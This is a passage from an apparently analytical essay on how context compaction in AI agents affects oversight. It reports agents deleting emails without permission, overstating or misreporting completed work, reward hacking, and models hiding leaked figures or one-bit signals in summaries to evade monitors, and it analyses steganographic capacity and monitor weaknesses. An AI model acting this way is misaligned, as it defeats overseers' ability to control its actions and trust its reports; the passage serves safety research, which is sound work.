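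Summaries lost less in real sessions. The researchers extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction in 44 coding sessions between people and agents. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, report a far lower survival rate, averaging 17%. They inserted 15 constraints, one at a time, into 50 long contexts for each of three kinds of work. The constraint normally appeared once, at the beginning, and each chat context combined more than a hundred separate conversations. Most of the summarisers were open models with smaller context windows. But artificial placement doesn't explain the whole difference, because no summariser kept more than 28.6% of the 126 constraints that were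 already present in real programming tasks. The survival rate evidently varies a great deal with the model and the kind of session.

In the same study, researchers asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, and told it not to act until they said so. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction to wait. When the instruction was repeated after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so it sometimes disobeyed the instruction even when it was in its context.

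Compacting earlier might help. In one of the three settings, survival was about 90% when Wang and colleagues compacted a context of 10,000 tokens, and it fell as the context grew. But compacting earlier also means compacting more often. If a rule had a 90% chance of surviving each compaction and never came back once lost, it would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten.

### Keeping rules outside the summary

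The obvious remedy is to stop relying on the summary to preserve the rules. Chen's version, Constraint Pinning, copies them into a separate store that compaction can't alter, puts them back word for word after every compaction, and checks that they are still in force in the new context. Violations returned to 0% for all seven models, and pinning added about 47 tokens per compaction. It didn't make the agents overcautious, since they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in an uncompacted context.

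Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and keep a running list of constraints, which the system appended to each summary. The list kept over 90% of the constraints in all three settings.

Chen acknowledges that pinning works only for rules that someone can quote, which excludes unwritten expectations. Chen also shows that people who control material the agent reads can make it more likely to lose a rule. Pinning can also fail when a message falsely claims to come from the operator and cancels the rules. Violations then rose to 17%, or 10% when the pinned text stated that nothing in the conversation could override it. Chen considers this the central open problem, because a model can't reliably recognise its operator from text alone. The operator would need a channel that other people can't write to.

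An overseer also needs to know what the agent did, but pinned instructions record only what the user asked for. If the company had pinned a rule against storing test answers, the monitor would have a reason to look for them, but the agent's summary would still include only the claim that the tests pass.

### Claims that lose their caveats

Compaction can also keep a claim but drop the information needed to judge it. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) studied systems in which one model proposes an action, others summarise and store the request, and a monitor decides whether to allow it. The proposal might come with a note that the action is authorised but that nobody has verified the authorisation. If the monitor is told only that the action is authorised, it has good reason to approve it.

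Hu wrote 40 requests that would be legitimate only with proper authorisation, such as giving a contractor access to company data. Each monitor saw the same request with different notes:

| Monitor | Authorisation marked unverified | Authorisation stated plainly | Authorisation marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9% | 98% | 98% |
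| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages are approval rates. Most of these monitors treated a plain statement almost the same as a verified one, and Mistral approved everything. The plain version also left out who had made the claim, so it differed by more than the word "unverified".

Ordinary processing produced the same loss. Two annotators checked the resulting notes and found that summarisers had dropped the unverified status in 10–13% of cases. Models that compressed the notes for storage dropped it in 36–90%. In a complete chain of summariser, memory and monitor, approval of the risky requests rose from 0–5% to 57–81%.

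The monitors had rejected 47% to 100% of safe requests when they could see the warning, and they stopped doing so once the chain removed it. The warning had made them more cautious about everything, so removing it reduced their ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones by less than the first set of figures suggests. The models in this chain were also small, and the summariser had only 1.5 billion parameters.

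A better summariser kept wording about a claim's status in 98% of cases, but two monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky requests. The summaries tended to state the authorisation in the main clause and put the caveat at the end, where it no longer clearly applied to the claim. Telling monitors to reject unverified claims worked for some models but made Llama refuse many legitimate requests. Hu recommends storing the status as a separate field attached to the claim, though the paper does not test a full system that does this.

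Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) did test such labels on long-term memory in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. They wrote 350 pairs of histories in which the same claim came either from the user or from a source that could not speak for the user. For example, a user may say "I live in Seattle", or a third party may say that the user lives there. The stored memory can read "The user lives in Seattle" in both cases, although only the user's own statement should allow the agent to change the user's profile.

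One study combined seven ways of writing memories with seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some memories implied more authority than their source had. The remaining combination stored none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the systems left out 74.0% of these claims, stored 17.8% with too much authority and 8.2% with their status intact. About two-thirds of the stored claims had therefore lost the information that should have restricted their use.

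Agents that worked from memories with no source took the forbidden action 50.3% of the time and the permitted one 49.4% of the time, so they could not tell the two cases apart. Zhan and colleagues then had a model label each memory with the authority of its source. In the full system, forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, while the number of permitted tasks completed hardly changed. Each label stays attached to one claim, so it does not get separated from that claim the way a caveat can.

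### How accurately agents report their own work

In the examples so far, the summaries left out a rule or a caveat that came from someone else. The example of the coding agent with the stored answers is about how well an agent describes its own actions.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from real sessions and compared them with the logs. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the log contradicted or did not support it. Of the reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The agents wrote these reports for users, and the summaries that agents write for their own next segment may differ.

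The researchers also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, to see what kinds of mistakes agents make. In 69.3% of these claims, the agent had overstated its success. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But the upload went to the wrong place, so the changes never reached the user's request. Because the tests and the upload were real, such a claim is hard to doubt without checking the log.

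A monitor with the log can catch most of these errors. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that searches the log for evidence of each claim in a report. It found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found 59.7% when the researchers gave it the log and just asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

Error rates also depend heavily on what a model has to condense. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) measured errors inside systems that search the web and write research reports. Summaries of single documents had error rates of 0.9% in one system and 14.9% in another, which the study attributes to the different underlying models. In a third system, a component that summarised all the documents from a search had an error rate of 62.0%. A summary at a boundary resembles this last task more closely, because it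 has to combine many files, tool results and lines of reasoning.

All these figures count only wrong statements. "The tests pass" is correct, so most of these studies would count it as faithful. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026), a checker model compares each reply with the work record and counts omissions as well as errors. The paper defines an omission as a key result of the work that the reply leaves out. A shortcut might not qualify, because it is a fact about how the agent got a result. To catch it, the checker would need instructions to look for facts that bear on whether the work is sound.

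*Parsing the Stream* (2026) describes a system that extracts facts from an agent's record as the agent works. The paper found that a simpler check, matching values word for word against the source, catches invented values but not missing or misinterpreted ones. An earlier version of the system silently dropped all but the last 40 of about 61 facts, though the 40 it kept could all have been accurate.

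### Keeping the full log

A developer could accept that summaries are incomplete and keep a full log as well. Inspect already stores every message after compaction, and OpenAI lets Astra search its earlier context windows in Codex. In the coding agent's case, a full log would contain the second segment's open reasoning about the stored answers, which a detector like the one Yang and colleagues built could check.

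This is a strong reply for anyone investigating after the event, although a log doesn't make the cause of a failure obvious. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents, on which the best of three early methods identified the step responsible in only 14.2% of cases. It also cites a study of existing agent logs, which rarely recorded approvals and never recorded times. The paper proposes that the software around the model record, at each compaction, which rules and identifiers the summary kept or dropped, with a pointer to the full transcript. An investigator could then see where a rule disappeared without rereading the whole run.

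The next segment still works from the summary. Salle and colleagues tested whether access to the old context would help. They saved it to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. Scores did not improve on any benchmark, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The researchers did not measure whether the file helped agents keep to the rules. But an agent will only check the file if it suspects it has forgotten something, and if the summary omits an instruction, the agent has no sign that it existed.

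An overseer may also read a log too late to prevent harm. In the inbox test, the log would show when the instruction to wait disappeared, but the emails would already be gone. To prevent the deletion, a monitor would have to compare the summary with the log before the next segment acted, which would mean reading the long record that the short state was supposed to let it skip.

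## How much a short text can hide

A monitor can read every word of a summary and still miss information that the model gets from it in the next segment. Premise 4 rules this out by requiring that a reader understand the carried-over state as the model does. Suppose the coding agent writes in its summary only that the tests pass, but some detail of the wording also lets it know in the next segment that the program returns stored answers. The agent could then avoid anything that might expose the shortcut, such as a new set of tests.

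How much an overseer should worry about hidden content in a short text depends on how much the text can hold and how well models can write and read that content.

### Omission, messages and hidden reasoning

Leaving something out is the simplest way to keep it from a monitor. Any model can do this, but the next segment then loses the information too. Steganographic messaging avoids that loss by hiding information the model already has inside innocent-looking text, where a later reader who knows the convention can recover it.

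In encoded reasoning, the model works through a problem in text that carries meaning for the model but not for an ordinary reader. If the text also looks innocent, this is called steganographic reasoning, and the model has to carry out the hidden steps while writing something believable about another subject.

| | Looks like ordinary text | Reaches the next segment | Model computes in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
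| Plain omission | Yes | No | No |
| Steganographic messaging | Yes | Yes | No |
| Encoded reasoning | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| Steganographic reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Omission breaks premise 3 and leaves premise 4 intact, because the monitor understands everything the summary states. The other three break premise 4.

Besides steganography, Schulz describes two forms of encoded reasoning. In linguistic drift, a model develops its own usage until its reasoning reads like an unfamiliar language. OpenAI's o3 already used some terms in non-standard ways. In alien reasoning, the model uses concepts that no person has, so a reader is like a layperson looking at a proof from an abstract branch of mathematics. Schulz expects that a model trying to hide its thoughts would start with a private dialect because, unlike steganography, it doesn't also have to make sense as something else.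 But a monitor can at least detect that it can't interpret a private dialect.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by UK AISI, which found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than its predecessors and uses more phrases with unclear meaning. Its reasoning was still generally understandable, and UK AISI expects that context would clarify some of the phrases. That analysis covered single exchanges. UK AISI also has preliminary evidence that Astra may become less legible in the later turns of a longer task, and runs with many resets consist largely of later turns.

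### The ceiling

If the text is the only path from one segment to the next, as the independence condition requires, simple counting limits what can get across. A vocabulary of *V* tokens allows *V*ⁿ different states of *n* tokens. The next segment has nothing else to go on, so it can't tell apart more than *V*ⁿ different pasts. With *q* for the task, *h* for everything before the boundary, *s* for the state and *f* for everything after it,

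I(*h*; *f* | *q*) ≤ I(*h*; *s* | *q*) ≤ *n* · log₂ *V*

The first term is the number of bits that the later work reveals about the earlier work to someone who already knows the task. It can't exceed the number the state reveals, because the next segment can't recover information that the state has lost. The state can't reveal more bits than it takes to pick one text out of all the texts of that length.

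Each token from a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷) can carry at most 17 bits. A 500-token summary can therefore carry at most 8,500 bits, or about one kilobyte, and a 4,096-token tail at most 69,632 bits. Counting shorter texts as well adds almost nothing to either figure.

By comparison, a latent state of 500 vectors, each with 8,192 numbers stored at 16 bits, could hold up to 65.5 million bits, about 7,700 times as much as the summary.

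These limits cover everything in the state, whether or not a reader can see it. They are also very loose, because almost all of the 2⁸⁵⁰⁰ possible summaries are gibberish.

### Why ordinary-looking text has less room

To pass as normal, a text has to keep to words that a writer might plausibly use at each point, and often there are only one or two. Entropy measures how much choice is left. If the possible next tokens have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, it is

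H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

A choice between two equally likely tokens has 1 bit of entropy. If one token has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. Entropy would reach 17 bits only if all 131,072 tokens were equally likely.

*A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the strictest standard for hiding messages in text. Texts with a hidden message must have exactly the same probabilities as texts without one, so that no statistical test can tell them apart. On average, a text that meets this standard can't hide more bits than its entropy. This is because the message is encoded by choosing among texts the model might have written anyway, and entropy measures how much choice there is.

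Most tokens in reasoning text leave the model little choice. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had the open model Qwen3-8B solve problems from two years of the AIME and measured the entropy at each of more than a million tokens. The entropy was below 0.01 for 50.64% of the tokens and above 0.672 for only 20%. If the measurements use natural logarithms, as is usual in this field, 0.672 is about 0.97 bits, so four in five tokens offered less than one bit of choice, compared with the ceiling of 17 bits. The average over all the tokens must still be at least 0.19 bits, because a fifth of them had 0.97 bits or more.

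The freest tokens in these data were words that link one step to the next, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", and the least free were word endings, code fragments and parts of mathematical expressions. A state that is mostly code, file names and numbers should therefore have less room for hidden content than one written in prose.

Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate the choice of linking words from the choice of content. Let *s* here be the probability that the next token is a connective or a piece of formatting. The entropy then splits exactly into three parts:

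H = H(whether to use one) + *s* · H(which one) + (1 − *s*) · H(which content)

Suppose the next word has a 50% chance of being one of four equally likely connectives, and otherwise can only be one particular content word. The choice of word then carries 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 bits. All of this information comes from whether a connective appears and which one, so it affects how the text moves along but not what it states.

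Connectives and formatting made up 26% to 41% of the fifth of positions with the highest entropy in models trained heavily on mathematics or taught by imitating a stronger reasoner. The share was 19% to 24% in the general, coding and instruction-following versions of Qwen2.5. So a good part of the free choice in reasoning text is in words and formatting that a monitor would hardly notice changing.

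But the choice of connective is related to the text that follows. "Wait", for example, tends to come before a change of approach. In one reasoning model, the connective and the content word after it shared 0.81 nats of information, or about 1.2 bits. A model that chose its connectives to carry a message might therefore disrupt its own reasoning. The disruption could be smaller in a summary, because the reasoning is already over.

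The entropy limit also depends on what the monitor compares the text with. A monitor that reads only a summary can't calculate how likely each word was given the original context, which the system has since deleted. It has to accept any plausible text, which leaves more room for hidden content than the strict standard does. "Ordinary" also has to mean ordinary for some reference model. If training had changed how a model writes all its summaries, the new style, including any hidden content, would be ordinary for that model.

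A reset makes the strict standard harder for a model to meet. In the systems that Feng and colleagues discuss, the sender and receiver start from the same prompt, and the receiver must reproduce the sender's word probabilities to recover the message. If their probabilities diverge, the rest of the message is lost. After a reset, the model no longer has the context from which it wrote its summary, so it can't reproduce those probabilities. It would need a cruder convention for hiding the message, which would probably carry fewer bits or be easier to notice.

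### What fits into 50 bits

Nobody has measured how many hidden bits per token a model could pass through its own summaries. Suppose the rate is 0.1 bits per token, about half the lowest average entropy consistent with the Qwen3 figures.

| Carried-over state | Ceiling | Hidden content at 0.1 bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 4,352 bits | 26 bits |
| 500-token summary | 8,500 bits | 50 bits |
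| 1,024-token summary | 17,408 bits | 102 bits |
| 4,096-token tail | 69,632 bits | 410 bits |

Five bits are enough to specify a letter, so 50 bits could spell out ten letters. A plan of 1,000 words, at five letters a word, would take 25,000 bits, or 500 summaries hiding 50 bits each. The model couldn't build up the plan over many summaries, because each summary replaces the one before it. To keep any hidden content, the model would have to repeat it in every later summary, which takes up room each time.

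Even a short hidden signal could be useful. With one bit, the coding agent could signal to its next segment whether the program really works. Ten bits could identify one of 1,024 plans, if the model had learned the list in training and so knew it in both segments. A reminder of a goal might need no more than ten bits, since the next segment could work out the details again, but it would have to do so in its chain of thought unless the plan was simple enough to work out without writing.

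A monitor could not rule out a one-bit signal by reading a single summary more closely, because whatever feature carried the bit would have one of its two values in an honest summary too. A short summary therefore protects well against a long hidden plan but hardly at all against a hidden yes or no.

### Hiding and reasoning at the same time

Room for hidden content matters only if models can use it. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) tested this by comparing messaging, encoded reasoning in plain sight and steganographic reasoning. It used three methods to get models to do each: examples in the prompt, reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning on finished examples.

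Each test of steganographic reasoning gave the model an ordinary request and a secret calculation. The model had to answer the request while recording the calculation's intermediate results in incidental features of its answer. In the messaging version, the prompt supplied the numbers, so the model had nothing to calculate. In the encoded version, the model had no ordinary request to answer and did the calculation in words with no apparent meaning. The researchers switched off the chain of thought and had the model do everything in its visible answer, so that weak control over its chain of thought couldn't explain a failure. A second model, GPT-5-mini, rated from 1 to 10 how suspicious the answers looked.

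One of the secret calculations was a running total, such as whether the sum so far is odd or even. A transformer can work this out for many positions in parallel, so a right answer doesn't prove that the model used its text. The other was a shell game, in which the model tracks a ball under one of five cups through a series of moves. If a widely held conjecture is true, a transformer can track the ball for only a limited number of moves without writing anything down.

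Schulz and colleagues first gave eight frontier models instructions and examples, with sequences of ten steps. Several models could accurately pass on numbers they were given without arousing suspicion, but almost none could do so with numbers they had to calculate along the way. The models got the first few steps right and then guessed. The researchers think the models calculated those first steps internally and only wrote down the results, which is messaging. On the shell game, no model scored higher with hidden text than with no reasoning at all. GPT-5.5 did benefit from encoded reasoning when the text didn't have to look innocent. NEST, an evaluation from February 2026, reportedly found no gain over meaningless filler text when models had to reason and conceal at the same time.

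Reinforcement learning gave the same pattern. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned encoded reasoning almost at once and messaging within about a hundred training steps. After 760 steps, its accuracy on steganographic reasoning was still 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. It recorded the first of the five values correctly but was close to guessing from the third onward. The 69% average is consistent with this, since a model that got the first value right every time, the second 95% of the time and each of the other three half the time would have the same average.

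Reinforcement learning can fail because a model never happens to produce the rewarded behaviour. Fine-tuning on correct examples avoids this problem, so the researchers used it to test what models could learn at all. The table gives the number of training steps each model needed to reach 95% accuracy when the running total had three possible values.

| Model | Total: messaging | Total: hidden reasoning | Cups: messaging | Cups: hidden reasoning |
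|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not by 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not by 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not by 21,000 | 1,900 | Not by 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not by 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Encoded reasoning took at most 200 training steps to learn in every case. Where models learned steganographic reasoning, it took 2.4 to 20 times as much training as messaging. The failures to learn it don't follow model size or task in any clear way. For example, gpt-oss-120B learned to hide its work on the cups task but not on the running-total task. Failures by Inkling, the largest model, are weaker evidence because the researchers stopped training it at only twice its messaging budget.

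Models learn each half of the skill quickly, so the difficulty must lie in combining them. Schulz and colleagues suggest that too much has to happen in a single pass through the network, though they did not test this explanation. In that pass, the model has to read its last hidden value, calculate the next one, encode it and continue the visible answer.

### Text full of arbitrary choices

Steganographic reasoning did succeed on one kind of request, in which the model had to solve a packing problem by trying many combinations of items of its choice. Given instructions and examples, GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models to keep a hidden running result correct over 24 steps. It got 92% of the secret answers right, compared with 46% when it had to answer without reasoning. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from guessing to 100% correct after about twenty steps of reinforcement learning.

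Those runs rewarded the model for each hidden value, which ordinary training would not do. In a further run, the researchers explained the convention to the model but rewarded only the final answer to the secret calculation. The 35-billion-parameter model learned nothing, but Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, about eleven times larger, reached 100% within 30 steps and began to record the intermediate values correctly.

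To check that successful models were using their hidden text, the researchers changed one value in it partway through. After the first three or four positions, no model recovered the true sequence. Some continued from the wrong value, and others lost track. The researchers call this good but not conclusive evidence, because changing the text also puts a model in an unfamiliar situation.

They think the packing problem was easier because the visible task doesn't depend on which combinations the model tries, so at those points the model has only the hidden task to do. They warn that the records of real agents contain many similar choices, such as variable names. A carried-over state might contain a few, such as the order in which it lists next steps or the names of files the agent has created. A 500-token summary has far fewer of these choices than a long work log, which limits how much reasoning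 it could hide but does little to prevent it from hiding a short message.

These results overstate in some ways what models could do by accident, because the researchers asked for the behaviour outright, supplied examples and used much simpler calculations than a harmful plan would need. The results may also underestimate the danger, because someone might find a convention that works in any text and is as easy to learn as the one for the packing problem. The researchers also used the strongest training methods only on small and medium-sized models, and only prompted the frontier models.

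### What a boundary demands

A model that hides its reasoning has to conceal a calculation while performing it. Passing a result across a segment boundary is easier, because the model has already done the calculation and only has to put the result in the summary to build on in the next segment. This takes messaging, the skill that every fine-tuned model in the study learned.

The study is more reassuring if the monitor reads the segments as well as the summaries. In the 96,000-token run described earlier, with eleven summaries of 500 tokens each, a model whose monitor reads only the summaries could think openly about a shortcut for thousands of tokens, hide one bit in the summary and think openly about the shortcut again in the next segment. The monitor would see none of this, and the model would never need steganographic reasoning. If the monitor also reads the segments, the model has to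 hide its thinking as well as the result, and nearly all the models failed at that or needed much more training to do it.

The next segment of a real run gets only the task and the state, so it could read a hidden message only if it had already learned the convention or could work it out from the text. In the experiments, the researchers described the convention to the model or trained the model on it. Even when models designed their own conventions, a fresh copy received a description before it tried to read the text. However, successive segments of a real run share the same weights, so a convention learned in training would be available to both.

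The model also has to get the hidden content into the right place. Schulz makes this point about systems that split a problem among several copies of a model, each of which sees only part of the text. A hidden message is useless unless it is in the part that the system passes on. An agent that writes its own summary doesn't have this problem, because it can put the hidden content directly in the summary, which is passed to the next segment. If a separate model writes the summary, anything hidden in the original reasoning has to survive that model's cuts and rewording. In *StegoMemory*, Mukhopadhyay and Nair (2026) found that the largest loss of hidden content came when agents wrote to memory, which cut the share of trials with intact content from 41.2% to 29.8%.

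### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, says the company has "not seen evidence of steganographic CoT reasoning" (CoT is chain of thought). The system card concludes that Astra cannot reason this way.

The main test gave Astra a software task and a secret mathematics problem. Astra had to solve the problem and hide the numerical answer in its code without a monitor noticing. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so that it couldn't produce the answer without working it out. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, almost always failed some problems that it could usually solve when it had nothing to hide. Astra solved them, but a monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time.

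The monitor had instructions to look for reasoning about an irrelevant mathematics problem, but a monitor in ordinary use has to recognise misbehaviour that nobody has described to it. Astra's reasoning also revealed what it was doing, so the result doesn't establish that a monitor would have found the hidden number without that reasoning. Finding the number itself matters at a boundary, because a summary can pass on an answer without the reasoning that produced it.

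Another OpenAI test suggests that its models can already hide short pieces of information in their output. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol a side task of leaking confidential financial figures, and both got the figures into a document. Astra usually hid them conspicuously, and a monitor that saw only the models' actions caught it more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was subtler. OpenAI attributes Astra's better score to poorer hiding and did not find that it was less intent on hiding the figures.

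OpenAI attributes most of the overall drop in the monitorability of Astra's chain of thought to shorter reasoning that leaves out or weakens the evidence a monitor relies on, and sometimes to no reasoning at all. In one test, researchers told Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack when the instructions didn't mention monitoring. When they mentioned the monitor, without asking Astra to avoid it, Astra wrote much less and the monitor missed some attacks, including some in which Astra used its tools without writing any reasoning. A monitor that also read Astra's actions still caught all the attacks.

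OpenAI infers that Astra could mostly evade monitoring on tasks it can do without a chain of thought. The range of such tasks is growing. UK AISI estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra can solve 30.9-minute competition mathematics problems half the time, compared with 3.6-minute problems for GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate may be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data. If it is roughly right, a model can now reach more substantial conclusions without writing any reasoning for a monitor to read, and could then pass them on in a few words of its next summary.

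## What training does to the carried-over text

Each segment of reasoning produces text that the next segment takes as input. The same network usually writes and reads this text, so training can change how it does both at the same time.

Four kinds of training pressure act on this text, and they don't all push the same way.

| Pressure | Text it should favour |
|---|---|
| Reward for finishing the task | Clear text at first, since the model already understands ordinary language; private text if training happens on a wording that works better |
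| Limits on length | Terse text, and perhaps private text if plain wording no longer fits |
| Penalties for what the text says | Silence if the next segment can do without the penalised content, private substitutes if it can't |
| Habits learned from graded answers | Text that reads clearly and looks good, but may leave out whatever looks bad |

### Reward for finishing the task

Delethink and InftyThink+ both train models across resets and reward the final answer. Neither reward includes a term for readability, but an answer-only reward doesn't penalize readable text either. Plain sentences also have an early advantage because they work from the start of training, whereas a private code has to arise by chance before training can reinforce it.

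Research on unbroken reasoning suggests that this kind of reward can help a monitor at first. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models with rewards for correct answers in the right format. They then added hints to test questions and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that a hint had influenced the answer. Their score multiplies the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags by the share of other answers that it clears, so a monitor that got 60% of each right would score 0.36.

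Training on mathematics raised the score by up to 0.11 in the first 300 steps, but the score ended slightly lower after another 500. Training on instruction-following raised it more, by 0.17 early on and a little more later. Adding instruction-following training after other training raised the best score from 0.42 to 0.57 for one model and from 0.54 to 0.64 for the other. This is mildly encouraging for summaries, because a model writes them on instruction.

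The gains in monitorability were associated with more predictable text and more attention to the prompt. They did not come from greater reliance on the reasoning, and attention from the answer to the reasoning tended to be lower in the more monitorable models. Xiong and colleagues warn of a false sense of monitorability. In a system with resets, the task stays in the prompt, so training could improve a monitor's score without making the next segment depend more on the state carried into it.

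Rewards are also often wrong. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. In one, the prompt set a word limit, but the model was rewarded for exceeding it. In another, the model scored two responses that people had rated equally good, and it was rewarded for favouring the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, it was rewarded for code that passed some of the tests but not all.

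By the end of training, the models exploited the faulty reward in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for control models trained on a correct one. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of these hacks. Some models reasoned mainly about how to stay within the length limit, then wrote answers three times as long. On the coding task, the reasoning sometimes shrank to a phrase such as "Output code". The models learned to do what was rewarded while discussing what the prompt asked for, even though nobody had penalised them for revealing anything.

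These experiments had no resets, but one follow-up resembled one. Yan and Hewitt gave reasoning from the trained models to the original, untrained model and had it write the answer. On the word-limit task, reasoning that only listed many topics to cover led the untrained model to exceed the limit about as often as reasoning that stated the faulty goal openly. The untrained model had never learned a private code, so the ordinary meaning of the text must have been enough to cause this. A summary could pass on a bad plan in the same way, as a list of next steps that looks harmless to a monitor.

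### Limits on length

A system can limit length with a fixed cap or with a charge for each token. A cap of 256 tokens gives the model no reason to prefer 100 tokens to 250, whereas a charge favours the shorter text even when there is room to spare. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common form of charge, in which a wrong answer earns nothing and a correct one of length *l* earns

1 − *γl*

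where *γ* is a small constant. If *γ* is 0.0001, a correct answer after 1,000 tokens earns 0.9 and one after 5,000 earns 0.5. InftyThink+ instead charges for extra rounds, which encourages fewer boundaries but not shorter summaries.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured how a length penalty affects unbroken reasoning. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions and penalized attempts longer than the median, but only when all of the model's attempts at that question were correct. A second model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. The monitorability score was the geometric mean of the two ratings.

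After 200 training steps, the median length of reasoning on a set of science questions had fallen from 681 tokens to 230, and the average score from 3.79 to 3.48. Accuracy also fell, from 50.4% to 44.3%, and on AIME problems from 77.9% to 58.8%. The compressed reasoning printed in the paper is still in English, but it skips steps. On one multiple-choice question, the compressed model wrote that many of the statements were false, then picked the right one without explaining what was wrong with any of the others. In these examples the model saved tokens by leaving steps out, which is a problem for premise 3 but not for premise 4.

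The same training may also have given the model more control over its reasoning text. The rate at which it followed instructions about how to write its reasoning rose from 3.2% to 9.1%. The model has fewer chances to break an instruction in a short text, but the rate was still 6.1% after adjusting for length.

### Does a tight limit keep the text plain?

Length matters most for premise 4, because a tight limit could push the wording toward ordinary language or away from it. On one view, a tight limit keeps the reasoning in ordinary language. A short text has little room for hidden content, and a model that used some of that room for something private would have to drop something useful. Ordinary words are also a code the model already knows, both when it writes the text and when it later reads it.

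Redwood Research makes the contrary argument that scarce tokens could make steganographic reasoning more likely, because a model would have an incentive to pack as much information as possible into each one. It raises this while discussing whether a system's text should count as readable only if the model writes a few tokens at a time. Redwood also suspects that models that produce thousands of tokens in parallel will be harder to follow, which favours a tight limit. It leaves open which argument is stronger.

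The effect of training on the carried-over text may depend on how much information the next segment needs. Suppose a state can hold 256 tokens and plain wording conveys 2 useful bits per token, or 512 bits.

- If the next segment needs 300 bits, plain wording fits and scarcity gives the model no reason to change it.
- If it needs 1,000 bits, plain wording loses almost half of them. The model would do better with a denser style of about 3.9 bits per token, and training would reward any such style it found.
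- If it needs 10,000 bits, no code can help, because 256 tokens can't carry more than 4,352 bits. The model has to work things out again from the task.

On this reasoning, the pressure towards private text should be greatest at intermediate limits, which are restrictive but still leave room for a denser code to help. Denser text need not be private, because abbreviations, symbols and dropped articles save space and remain readable up to a point.

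An experiment could settle the matter by training the same model on the same task with several state sizes, such as 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, and measuring legibility and dependence at each. The amount of new reasoning per segment would have to stay the same. Under Delethink's usual rule, a longer tail leaves less room for new tokens, so the experiment would otherwise vary both.

To measure legibility, the researchers could ask people, and models that had no part in the training, to continue from each state or answer questions about it, then compare their results with the trained model's. If the gap widened over training, that would suggest the wording was becoming harder for anyone but the trained model to understand. To measure dependence, the researchers could change a fact in the state and check whether the model's later work reflects the change.

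If a tight limit on the carried-over text encourages private text, the gap should widen as the text gets shorter, at least until the model stops relying on it. If a tight limit keeps the text plain, the gap should stay level or narrow while the model still relies heavily on the text. A small gap would support neither view if the model relies little on the text, because it would gain little by encoding anything there.

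Xiong and colleagues came closest to this, though with a cap on the whole chain of thought and no resets. They trained R1-Distill 1.5B on mathematics three times, with a different maximum length each time, and applied their hint test:

| Maximum length in training | Mathematics | Code | Science | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 6,144 tokens | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
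| 8,192 tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

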